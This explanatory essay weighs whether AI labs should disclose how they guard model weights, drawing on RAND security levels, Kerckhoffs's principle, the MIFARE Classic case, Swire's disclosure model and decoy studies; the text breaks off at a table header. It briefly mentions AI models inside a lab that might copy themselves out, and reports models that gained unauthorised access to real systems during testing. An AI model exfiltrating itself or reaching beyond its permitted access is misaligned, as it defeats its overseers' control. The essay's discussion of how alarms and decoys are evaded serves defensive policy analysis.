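# Should AI labs disclose how they secure their models? Transparency versus security through obscurity

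## What a lab can reveal about its security, and to whom

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold files and research secrets that criminals, competitors and governments want to steal. Each lab has to decide how much to say about how it protects them, including which defences it has, where they are weak and what has gone wrong. People who favour disclosure point out that the public bears much of the risk of a theft and cannot judge defences it knows nothing about. Those who favour secrecy answer that describing a defence also helps anyone trying to get past it. Security engineers use the term "security through obscurity" for protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system is built or run. Many of them distrust it, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the nineteenth-century rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except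 the key.

### Model weights and the people who want them

A lab's most valuable file contains its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, says a thief would target the weights first because they condense all the expensive steps of training: the data, the algorithmic improvements, and computing that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would only have to pay to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and work out its architecture, which might be possible from the weights themselves. The lab could not monitor the stolen copy or limit its use.

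Nobody can undo the theft of a model. A lab can withdraw a model from sale if customers misuse it, but, as the evaluation group METR noted in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a trained model can still be stolen after the lab stops using it. A thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

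Labs also guard their algorithmic insights, the research findings that make training cheaper or models better. RAND observed in a follow-up study that these are small enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so they are harder to protect than a file of several terabytes.

Openness about security is separate from the release of weights. Some labs publish a model's weights, and RAND noted that guarding particular copies has no value after that. A lab can describe its defences at length while keeping its weights closed, or release one model's weights without disclosing how it secures the network that holds the next model.

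The would-be thieves differ in means and motive. Criminals want something to sell or hold for ransom. Insiders, such as disgruntled employees, already have some of the access an outsider would have to gain, and RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* extends the category to AI models working inside a lab, which might try to copy themselves out.

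Rival firms can try industrial espionage, or they can use distillation, which doesn't require access to a model's weights. They send the model large numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported in September that the NSA, CISA and the FBI had accused China-based AI companies of distilling American models.

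Among attackers, states have the most resources. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in, and judged that eight were probably feasible only for highly capable attackers, most of them state-backed. Labs have begun hiring to counter this threat. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026).

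### Five security levels, and where the labs stand

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by capability and defined a security level to match each. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs; untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
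| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, external security reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, insiders | Two-person approval of changes to sensitive code, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, secrecy about the weight security system, four independent layers |
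| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network or in purpose-built tamperproof hardware, eight independent layers |

RAND described these lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and nobody certifies that a lab meets them. The experts behind them also disagreed more about the higher security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim that a lab "is at SL3" is therefore an estimate, and its reliability depends on who made it.

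Published estimates put most labs around the middle of the scale. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, guessed in the talk *Security* that most labs were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, and added that no lab had stated this publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the labs broadly at SL3 and credits Anthropic with some SL4-type measures. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* expects that, by default, labs will automate AI research before they reach it.

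On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, told the paper that they were "not even fully" there. Anthropic disputed the characterisation, saying that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection is fair, and it also weakens the other estimates, since none of them comes with published evidence from inside a lab.

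Anthropic's own account is better evidence, because a company gains little by understating its defences. In a risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It said that no frontier developer meets the bar of defending against them. This fits the outside estimates quite well, since it rules out SL4 and leaves room for doubt about SL3, which is supposed to cover insiders.

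Rosen's remedies for the gap include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Both could slow model development, which gives labs a commercial reason to delay the work and outsiders a reason to ask how much of it the labs have done.

### Five kinds of security information

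"Information about security" covers things that have little in common, and a good deal of the disagreement about disclosure comes from lumping them together.

Live secrets are facts that stop protecting a system once an attacker learns them, such as passwords, cryptographic keys, the rules that trigger monitoring alarms, and the location of a honeypot (a decoy, such as a fake copy of the weights, that triggers an alert when opened). One such secret, an API key (a code that lets a program use a model), was exposed at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain the key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The contractors took no weights, but the access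 remained available for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

Many security designs still work when an attacker knows them. For example, RAND's SL4 would use hardware to limit the data leaving a weight storage site each year to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5 percent. At that rate, copying the full weights would take twenty years, even if the thief knew about the limit. A compressed or partial copy might be nearly as useful to a thief, so RAND advises a wide margin. Alarm thresholds are different, because a thief who knows one can stay just below it.

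Anthropic has published some design work in its safety roadmap, including a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. It also reports there that it built test environments for work cut off from outside networks but did not give physical security the same attention. That last remark is about Anthropic's security posture rather than its designs. Security posture is the overall state of an organisation's defences at a given time, including its known weaknesses.

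Little is publicly known about labs' security posture. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists insider threat detection, access controls and confidential computing (hardware that protects data while a machine is using it) among the practices that leading developers may or may not have in place; outsiders could not tell. Labs also do not always control this information, because a handful of people with a commercial product can find a weakness and choose whether to disclose it. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

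Incidents are events in which security failed or somebody bypassed it, with or without harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) returns to three cases that the company had reported in July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. It traces them to a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment. Other companies can use an account like this to check their own set-ups.

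Assurance is an outsider's judgement of whether a lab's defences are as good as the lab says. Brundage (2026) proposed a system of audits for AI labs and argued that outsiders currently lack reliable ways to judge whether the labs' safety and security claims are accurate. Even without much supporting detail, a competent examiner's finding that a lab's controls are adequate can be useful to customers while revealing little to thieves.

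### Who might be told

The California report asks both what a developer should disclose and to whom, and advises policymakers to consider who is best placed to use the information. Members of the public can press for rules, customers can take their data elsewhere, and investors can sell their stakes. Regulators can order fixes where the law allows it. Auditors can compare what a lab says with what it does, and other labs can check their own systems for the same weakness.

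Few people want the same disclosure rule for all five kinds of information and all of these audiences. Nobody in this debate asks a lab to publish its keys. METR, while arguing for more openness, grants that transparency "does sometimes trade off against security" and that labs need not share everything. Yet even closely held information should be shared with some outsiders. At SL3, RAND would have a lab hire an elite team to attack it and give that team the system's design, its code and employee credentials.

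People who otherwise agree disagree about whether to publish security designs. At SL4, RAND tells a lab to treat significant parts of its weight security system as sensitive, store the documents securely and discuss them only in secure places. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) openly published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is meant to protect against the most capable states. The two policies can be compatible if the general blueprint is public and the plan of a particular data centre is not, but it is hard to say where one ends and the other begins. Anthropic drew such a line in its February 2026 risk report, which includes a section on notable controls for weight security directly after an appendix that the company redacted.

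How much a lab can reveal about its weaknesses depends largely on whether it is telling a regulator or the public. Anthropic has said publicly which attackers its safeguards don't cover, but a list of the specific gaps would be a different kind of disclosure. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, whose proposals cover more than security. For the models that labs use in-house, they weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each category of information in public documents or in the private periodic reports that new rules in California, New York and the European Union require.

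There is strong demand for peers to share information about incidents. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field needs most. Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. The respondents meant dedicated, trusted channels between labs, industry and government. A lab could support such channels while opposing publication of the same facts. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh. Several of the authors work for a firm that sells such audits, a conflict of interest they disclose.

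A lab can also share an audit's findings in more detail with one audience than with another. In its Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI committed to sharing audit findings with "internal stakeholders" and summarising them publicly. The quoted passage does not specify how much a summary must contain to count as accountability.

### The case for each side

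METR argues for disclosure on the grounds that a lab building a dangerous model exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. It holds that those people deserve to know what the lab is doing about the danger, and that independent experts should scrutinise the measures. RAND adds a practical reason. When a lab sets its security entirely in private, one team's idiosyncratic view of the threat can have consequences far beyond the company, and outsiders cannot correct a view they have not seen.

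RAND accepts that labs hold a good deal of information about their defences that they cannot responsibly communicate. The most capable attackers research each target individually, and a published account of a lab's defences saves them part of that work. Disclosure is also irreversible, whereas a lab that has said too little can say more later. If the extra detail helps someone copy the weights, the lab cannot undo that either. But the irreversibility of theft is also a reason against secrecy wherever secrecy lets a lab leave a known gap open until somebody uses it.

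## Kerckhoffs's principle and what it implies for an organisation

Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle in *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article in a French military journal. Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, wanted a cipher for an army, whose commanders would share one method for years and could not change it at short notice. The best known of his six requirements is that the method must not need to be secret, so that it can fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. The next is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

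Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of the equipment, which is the tables, code dictionaries or machines that people need to apply the method. He saw no need to suspect clerks of treachery. If many people carry a secret device, he argued, the enemy may capture it in any battle that one of them fights in. He condemned the code dictionary the French army was using on that ground alone.

### From ciphers to computer systems

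In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon stated the rule formally. He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used" and defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, T₁, T₂ and so on. The sender chooses a key *i*, which selects one of them, and turns the message M into the coded text E = TᵢM. The enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. A system with only one key therefore gives no secrecy, because the enemy knows everything that the intended reader knows.

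Shannon expected the objection that codebreakers often don't know which system they face. He replied that one can count this uncertainty as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell which of three equally likely ciphers produced a message, the choice among them adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the key and at most triples the enemy's search. Adding ten bits to the real key multiplies the search by 1,024. An entirely new design protects better at first, since the enemy cannot list it as a candidate, but Shannon thought its users must expect the enemy to discover it eventually.

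In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder extended the rule to computer systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under the heading "open design", they wrote that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect than a design, and never on the ignorance of attackers. Their reasons were that reviewers can examine an open mechanism without making it less secure, that sceptical users can check that it is good enough for their purpose, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

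Saltzer and Schroeder noted in a footnote that some people used to military security partly disagreed. They accepted that a mechanism should not depend on secrecy, but still wanted to keep its design secret because that would make breaking in harder and, especially, increase the risk of getting caught. Four decades later, Levchenko (2017) was still teaching computer security students from that page, including the footnote, in *CSE 127*.

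### The argument by premises

The case for open design has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designs leak.
2. A leaked design is costly to replace, while a leaked key is cheap to replace.
3. Outsiders who study a design find flaws that its makers missed.
4. So security should rest on the key.

The web reference article *Kerckhoffs' Principle* lists the ways designs leak. Enemies capture equipment and people, buy a device and put its chips under a microscope, watch software run step by step, or bribe and threaten staff. Much of this applies only to products that many people own, such as smart cards, and not to a lab's internal network, which an attacker can't buy. The lab's design is more likely to leak through the people who built it, some of whom will later work for competitors.

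Replacing a key can take minutes, while replacing a design means building a new one and getting everybody to switch. The security researcher Steven Bellovin described cryptography as trading the insecurity of a communication link for the insecurity of a key, on the assumption that a few keys are easier to protect than many kilometres of wire. Kerckhoffs thought it essential that users could change the key, but he was less confident about this than his followers, calling it a deceptive advantage that an army should not count on through a long campaign. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, argue that modern engineers remember his ban on secret methods and often forget his demand for replaceable keys. Without replaceable keys his argument fails, because a secret that nobody can change is no better than a secret design.

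Kerckhoffs illustrated the value of outside review with a story from the Russo-Turkish war. A coded dispatch from a French military attaché reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try reading it without the key, and within a few hours the officer had broken a cipher the ministry trusted with its secrets. Some organisations have competent critics on staff, though. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* makes an exception for major intelligence agencies, whose own codebreakers can attack a secret design.

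Leaks and replacement costs are reasons to build a system that would stay secure if exposed, but they give its owner no reason to expose it. The value of review is the only premise that supports exposing it, and only if the owner cannot get equally good reviewers in private.

### A secret cipher that failed

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless smart card made by NXP Semiconductors. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) reports that, by NXP's count, about 200 million were in use in 2008, some 85 percent of the market. London's Oyster travel card and its Dutch equivalent relied on it, and many office buildings used it to control entry. To protect its exchanges with a reader, the card used a 48-bit key and a cipher called CRYPTO1, whose design NXP kept secret.

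Two groups worked out the design in different ways. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* describes how Nohl, Evans and colleagues reconstructed the cipher from the chip alone with a mostly automated method, which many engineers had thought would be too expensive. The UVA Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008) records that members of the team announced their first results in December 2007. At Radboud University in the Netherlands, Garcia and colleagues left the chip intact and studied the signals between cards and readers, using a device that cost about €40.

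Both groups found serious flaws. The Radboud team could recover a secret key from a genuine reader in less than a second, and demonstrated this on the London and Dutch systems. Even a perfect cipher would have been vulnerable with a 48-bit key, which allows only about 281 trillion possibilities. Nohl (2008) estimated that a $100,000 cluster of programmable chips could try them all in 50 minutes.

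According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008), NXP asked a Dutch court to stop the Radboud team from publishing, arguing that the article would help criminals break into security systems and travel free. The court refused. The Next Web's *Free public transport in Hong Kong, Britain and The Netherlands* (2008) quotes its view that the damage to NXP came from making and selling a flawed chip rather than from the article.

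Replacement was slow, and seven years later the MIFARE Classic was still the most widely deployed contactless smart card in the world, according to *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (Meijer and Verdult, 2015). The university card examined in *Reverse Engineering and Security Evaluation of Commercial Tags for RFID-Based IoT Applications* (2024) still used the broken MIFARE Classic design. Its issuer had also never changed the default keys common to every card of its type, although keys are supposed to be the one part that is easy to change. In other systems the keys were hard to change. Every card and reader in some building-access systems might share one key, according to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008), so replacing it would mean updating them all.

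The case supports distrusting secret designs more strongly than it supports publishing designs. Nohl noted that good cryptography is very hard on such small chips, so NXP might have sold a weak cipher even if it had published the design. He also conceded that obscurity adds security in the short run. But the transport companies that bought the cards had no way to check the cipher before they built ticketing systems around it, which put them in the position of Saltzer and Schroeder's sceptical user.

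### Bellovin's reading

In the RISKS Digest (2009), a long-running forum on the dangers of computer systems, Bellovin pointed out that Kerckhoffs required a system to stay secure after the enemy has stolen it. He thinks many people misread this as saying that designs should be public. He saw no single answer to the separate question of whether a system's owner gains more by publishing it or by keeping it secret. He strongly suspected that codebreaking is much harder without access to the algorithm, but noted that codebreakers have managed it.

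*Kerckhoffs' Principle* reproduces a later comment in which Bellovin expanded on this. A former official of the computer security centre at the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had told him that its staff assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. Bellovin saw nothing wrong with secrecy as a further hurdle once designers have planned for that. British codebreakers working on Germany's Enigma machine, for example, were held up for a time because they did not know how its keyboard connected to its rotors.

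Bellovin is right about the often-quoted sentence, but Kerckhoffs went further two pages later. He told the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only one that military schools could teach openly, students could pass on to anybody, and neighbouring countries could copy if they wished. He believed that officers who had studied codebreaking would avoid the mistakes that give keys away. This is a reason for a lab to tell its own staff how its defences work, which it could do without telling anyone else.

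In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) tried to write the principle into a statement for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. They described the IETF as enthusiastic about open discussion of security methods and as favouring "open but prudent" discussion of vulnerabilities. The draft was an individual proposal and expired without becoming a standard. It covered protocols and products, but not what an organisation should say about its own defences.

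Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that a few of the 1975 principles had become staples of security practice, but that efforts to codify such principles for general use had met with little success. A column in *Communications of the ACM* proposed that vendors should not refuse to disclose critical components to people who can demonstrate a need to know. This rule suits whole systems better, and it would let an examiner inspect the components without the vendor publishing anything.

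### What plays the part of the key in a lab?

A key is small, few people hold it, and its owner can replace it quickly after a leak. A lab has many keys, such as passwords and the cryptographic keys that unlock stored weights. The weights, the lab's most closely guarded secret, correspond to the message that a cipher protects rather than to a key. If they leak, the lab cannot issue new ones that make the stolen copy useless. Some things called keys are also hard to replace. When voting-machine code from the manufacturer Diebold leaked, reviewers at Johns Hopkins University found an encryption key written into the source file, as Communications of the ACM recounted.

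Most of what a lab might disclose falls between a key and a design, but one can test each item by asking whether the protection would still work if a thief knew about the item, and how easily the lab could change it after a leak. The table applies this test to five items.

| Item | Would protection survive a thief's knowing it? | How easily can the lab change it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
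| Two-person approval rule | Yes, if the approvals are independent | Slowly, but a leak does not require it | The lab can publish it |
| List of staff with weight access | Only if no one person can release the weights | Slowly; staff are hard to replace | Plan for a leak, but do not publish names |
| Supplier list | Only if each supplier's access is limited | Slowly; contracts run for years | Plan for a leak, and show it to examiners |
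| Unpatched faults | No | As fast as the lab can repair them | Keep secret only until the repair |
| Detection rules | In part | Often within hours | Treat as a key: keep secret and change often |

The two-person rule is the most convincing example of open design. Saltzer and Schroeder called the idea "separation of privilege" and gave the example of a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. When two people must both approve an action, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to authorise it. A thief who reads that a lab has such a rule learns that one accomplice is not enough. The rule fails if a single administrator can reset both approvers' passwords, and an outside reader of the published rule might think to ask about that. It also fails if the second approver approves every request, which no reader could discover from the published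 rule.

Publishing the names of staff with access to the weights would help a thief decide whom to bribe, threaten or trick. It would barely help outside reviewers, who cannot find a flaw in a list of names. A determined state can probably assemble much of the list anyway from research papers and professional profiles, so a lab should design its controls assuming that a thief has it. The number of people with access is more useful to outsiders. Kerckhoffs worried about how many people share a secret, and a lab could disclose whether that number is twenty or two thousand without naming anyone.

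A supplier list is more useful to a reviewer, since attackers often get in through suppliers. The RISKS Digest carried a 2009 *Wall Street Journal* report that spies had copied several terabytes of data on the Pentagon's Joint Strike Fighter after entering through the networks of two or three contractors. The project's main contractors were public knowledge, so protection had to come from limits on what each contractor held. AI labs have the same problem, as Anthropic found when workers at its data-labelling vendors obtained a key to its models. A reviewer who sees the full list can check whether those limits exist and notice when several labs depend on the same small firm. Publishing the list would benefit the public less and would give thieves a set of targets.

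Unpatched faults fail Kerckhoffs's test, because the defence stops working once an attacker knows about them, and an attacker can find them without the lab's help. Bellovin and Bush argued that hiding a vulnerability makes repair less likely and exploitation more likely, though they accepted the custom of giving a manufacturer a short early warning before anyone publishes. Part of their reasoning was that users of a flawed product should be able to protect themselves. This doesn't apply to a fault in a lab's own network, because only the lab can fix it, and telling the public beforehand mostly helps thieves. But a lab can still neglect the faults it keeps to itself, so it needs somebody, such as an auditor with a deadline, to make sure that the secrecy is temporary.

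Detection rules come closest to being a key. They are compact, and a small team can hold them and change many of them in an afternoon. But they are much easier to guess than a real key. If an alarm goes off when someone copies too much data, and a thief can think of ten plausible thresholds, the secret contains about 3.3 bits of information on Shannon's measure, compared with 128 or more for a modern cryptographic key. A cautious thief can avoid guessing by staying below the lowest of the ten. A lab has good reason to keep its detection rules secret, but it also needs a defence that still works when the thief knows everything, such as the hardware cap on outgoing data that RAND recommends.

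### Where the comparison with a cipher breaks down

A published cipher stays the same while people study it, but a lab hires staff, buys equipment and changes its software every day, so a description of its defences starts to go out of date immediately. A reviewer who finds no flaw in the description has learned something about the plan, but less about the state of the building and the network a month later. Even for software, Saltzer and Schroeder warned that nobody had a complete method for building large general-purpose systems without security flaws. They offered open design as one of eight working principles, not as a guarantee.

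A lab's security system also includes people, unlike a cipher. Kerckhoffs could leave the loyalty of clerks out of his argument because if a clerk betrayed a key, the army would lose only that key and the messages sent with it. An engineer with access to the weights may have debts, or relatives in a country whose government wants the weights, and the lab cannot replace engineers the way an army replaces keys. Engineers who resign also take their knowledge of the defences with them. Separation of privilege helps because a thief then has to corrupt two people, which is harder but still possible.

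Staff can also know about weaknesses and keep quiet. Communications of the ACM gave the example of the two space shuttle disasters, in which people at NASA had known about the faulty seals and the debris damage before the fatal flights. A lab that keeps its security secret from most of its employees can't use them as reviewers.

In the RISKS Digest, Fred Cohen, a computer security consultant, asked believers in openness how many of them would give him everything that everyone in their organisation knew about it, with orders to do harm, and still expect him to do no better than he would with no information. Few people would agree to that. Cohen's point is sound, but it doesn't refute Kerckhoffs, who required a system to stay secure even if attackers know how it works. Kerckhoffs never claimed that information is useless to an attacker. Cohen's challenge does show how far most organisations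 are from meeting that requirement. He said that most of those he had seen were unable or unwilling to spend what it would take to make full disclosure safe.

The comparison is weakest on outside review. Anyone with the description of a cipher can attack it at a desk, and the Radboud team needed only cheap equipment and a card reader. Readers of a lab's security policy can spot a missing control, but they cannot test whether the staff follow the policy or whether the alarms work, and breaking in to check would be a crime. Diebold said an older version of its voting software had passed rigorous tests, but many tests of election equipment took place in secret, so Communications of the ACM concluded that outsiders could not tell how rigorous they were.

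For an organisation, the nearest equivalent to publishing a cipher is therefore hiring a team to attack it, which RAND recommends from SL3 upwards. The team starts out knowing how the lab's security works, as Shannon assumed an enemy would, and tests the defences in place at the time.

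## When obscurity adds real protection

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an organisation must not rely on obscurity alone, but may add it to defences that would hold without it. The added obscurity is meant to raise the work factor, which is the time, money and risk involved in a successful attack.

In *Security Through Obscurity* (CERIAS, 2008), Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford argued that people were misusing the slogan "no security through obscurity", which he accepted some of the blame for spreading in talks and a textbook around 1990. He wrote that secrecy makes an attacker work harder, and that the attacker may have to probe the system to get past it, which gives the defenders a chance to notice. He also noted that most software already relies on obscurity, since a flaw that nobody has found does no harm. But he thought that owners who try to hide a known flaw indefinitely will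 fail against determined opponents, and that nobody should use secrecy as the primary protection.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, wanted to explain why computer scientists distrust secrecy while soldiers rely on it. In a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki summarises in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he classified disclosures by how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders. This gives four combinations, shown here with examples from an AI lab.

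| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts anyone can look up, such as an office address | Open source: the design of a two-person approval rule |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the location of decoys | Information sharing: a break-in method that thieves are using against several labs |

How much disclosure helps attackers depends largely on whether they are attacking for the first time. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the theory, compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but later ones walk around it. Secrecy therefore loses value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn.

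Swire illustrated this with a program that has twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. A hacker with one copy would be foolish to try, but one with many copies can sacrifice a few to find the twelfth.

Hidden surveillance is an exception. An intruder can pass a concealed camera many times without learning that it exists, so the camera can stay secret through repeated attacks. Swire concluded that openness suits firewalls and mass-market software better than it suits intrusion detection.

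Swire (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, argued that openness is the right choice more often for computers than for physical sites, because computers are attacked more often and their attackers can communicate more easily. Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, objected that Swire had not tested his theory, and that "attacking" a program usually means studying it on one's own computer, as often as one likes. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, argued in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) that defenders find it hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and make bad decisions if they guess too low. Swire agreed that the estimate is often hard.

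Thieves can study commercial firewalls and operating systems at leisure, so hiding which ones a lab uses delays them only a little. Secrecy about the lab's internal network gives more protection, because thieves run some risk of discovery each time they test it.

Swire found that publication helps defenders most when many independent users need the information and nobody can reach them privately. A lab can inform its own security staff privately, so publication would mainly help outsiders, such as reviewers and other labs with the same weakness.

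### What ten secrets are worth

Suppose a thief must discover ten facts about a lab before copying its weights, such as which servers hold them and who can approve a transfer. Learning each fact takes one probe, and the lab has a 5 percent chance of detecting each probe. The lab then has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of detecting the thief during the ten probes. If the lab's own publications supply six of the facts, the thief needs only four probes, and the chance of detection falls to about 19 percent (1 − 0.95⁴).

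The numbers are invented, but varying them shows when secrecy matters. The last two columns give the chance that at least one of five thieves, each trying independently, learns everything without being detected.

| Detection chance per probe | One thief, ten probes | One thief, four probes | Five thieves, ten probes each | Five thieves, four probes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
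| 5% | 60% | 81% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 11% | 41% | 43% | 93% |

Secrecy helps most when a lab already watches its network closely. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, publishing the six facts almost quadruples a single thief's chance of staying hidden. If it is 1 percent, publishing them hardly matters, because the thief will probably succeed anyway. Secrecy also does little against many attackers unless detection is good.

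*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) applies similar mathematics to attackers who use AI to make many different attempts. In one example, a target has 15 layers of defence, each taking an average of 20 attempts to break, and detects 5 percent of attempts. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them gets through undetected is below 5 percent. Doubling the number of layers cuts that chance to roughly one in a hundred million.

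If we combine the two examples, so that each of Lohn's attackers first has to discover the ten secret facts, the chance of a breach would be about 2.6 percent. Publishing six of the facts would raise it to about 3.6 percent. Secrecy helps, but extra layers help far more. Lohn's model assumes that the layers fail independently and that the defender repairs all of them after detecting an attack, so real systems will do worse.

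No lab knows its true detection rate for this kind of probing. Commenting on Spafford's post, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out that one can calculate the odds of guessing a random key but not a secret design. A lab could get a rough figure by hiring two teams of testers, telling only one about its defences, and comparing how often it catches each.

### How secrets lose their value

Some of the ten facts will leak even if the lab doesn't publish them, for example when staff leave, and the calculation leaves this out. If each fact has a 10 percent chance of leaking in any year, about four of the ten will have leaked after five years. The thief's chance of staying unseen will have risen from 60 to about 74 percent, and the lab may not know which facts have leaked.

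AI also lets attackers learn more without touching the network. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) describes how a model can profile an industrial plant before any intrusion by combining manuals, job adverts, procurement notices and forum posts. The paper suggests that this profile may be more accurate than the defender's own picture of the site. Reading a job advert triggers no alarm, so each fact an attacker learns this way means one less risky probe of the network.

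Unusual systems used to have some protection because few people bothered to study them. Taking a program apart requires about the same effort whether it has ten users or ten million, so attackers concentrated on popular software. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents are reducing that effort. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports the same change in consumer robots, which used to be protected by the specialised knowledge needed to attack them. A lab's in-house tools are also rare, but that will protect them less as this work gets easier.

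A defender can restore some of obscurity's value by changing the details an attacker has learned. Swire suggested filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times, so that each attack resembles a first attack. A lab might rotate server addresses or move its stored files. Swire warned that frequent changes burden legitimate users and can introduce new faults, so this approach suits details that are easy to change.

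### Decoys, and whether attackers should know about them

This kind of secrecy is passive, since the lab only withholds information. In active deception, the lab supplies false information, for example by placing fake servers among the real ones. Legitimate users have little reason to touch a decoy, so contact with one is a strong sign of an intruder. In the calculation above, decoys raise both the number of probes and the chance of detecting each one.

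Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, a US government researcher, has tested decoys on professional red-teamers, people whom organisations pay to attack their networks. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a pilot in which a team of three attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. At first the team did not know about the decoys, which made up 19 percent of the machines on the part of the network where they were placed but attracted 83 percent of the team's attacks. The researchers then told the team about the decoys, which made them more cautious but no better at avoiding them. The third time, the researchers removed the decoys but told the team that some were present. The team confidently labelled several real machines as fake and never worked out that there were no decoys.

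Before the fourth attack, the researchers gave the team the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. Knowing what triggered an alert, the team avoided detection, but only by using slower, older methods. A pilot with three people and no control group is weak evidence, but it suggests that revealing how decoys work harms security more than revealing that they exist.

The next experiment, described by Divis, Jones and colleagues (2019) in *The Tularosa Study*, was larger. They believed it was the largest of its kind on professional red-teamers. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed results from 123 participants, each of whom spent a day attacking an identical copy of a network with 50 real machines. Half the groups also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans but could not be broken into. The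 researchers also warned half the groups, independently of whether they faced decoys, that "there may be deception on the network". EternalBlue, in the last column, is a well-known attack on Windows computers.

| Decoys present? | Warned? | Participants | Successful break-ins reported (average) | EternalBlue alerts on real machines (average) |
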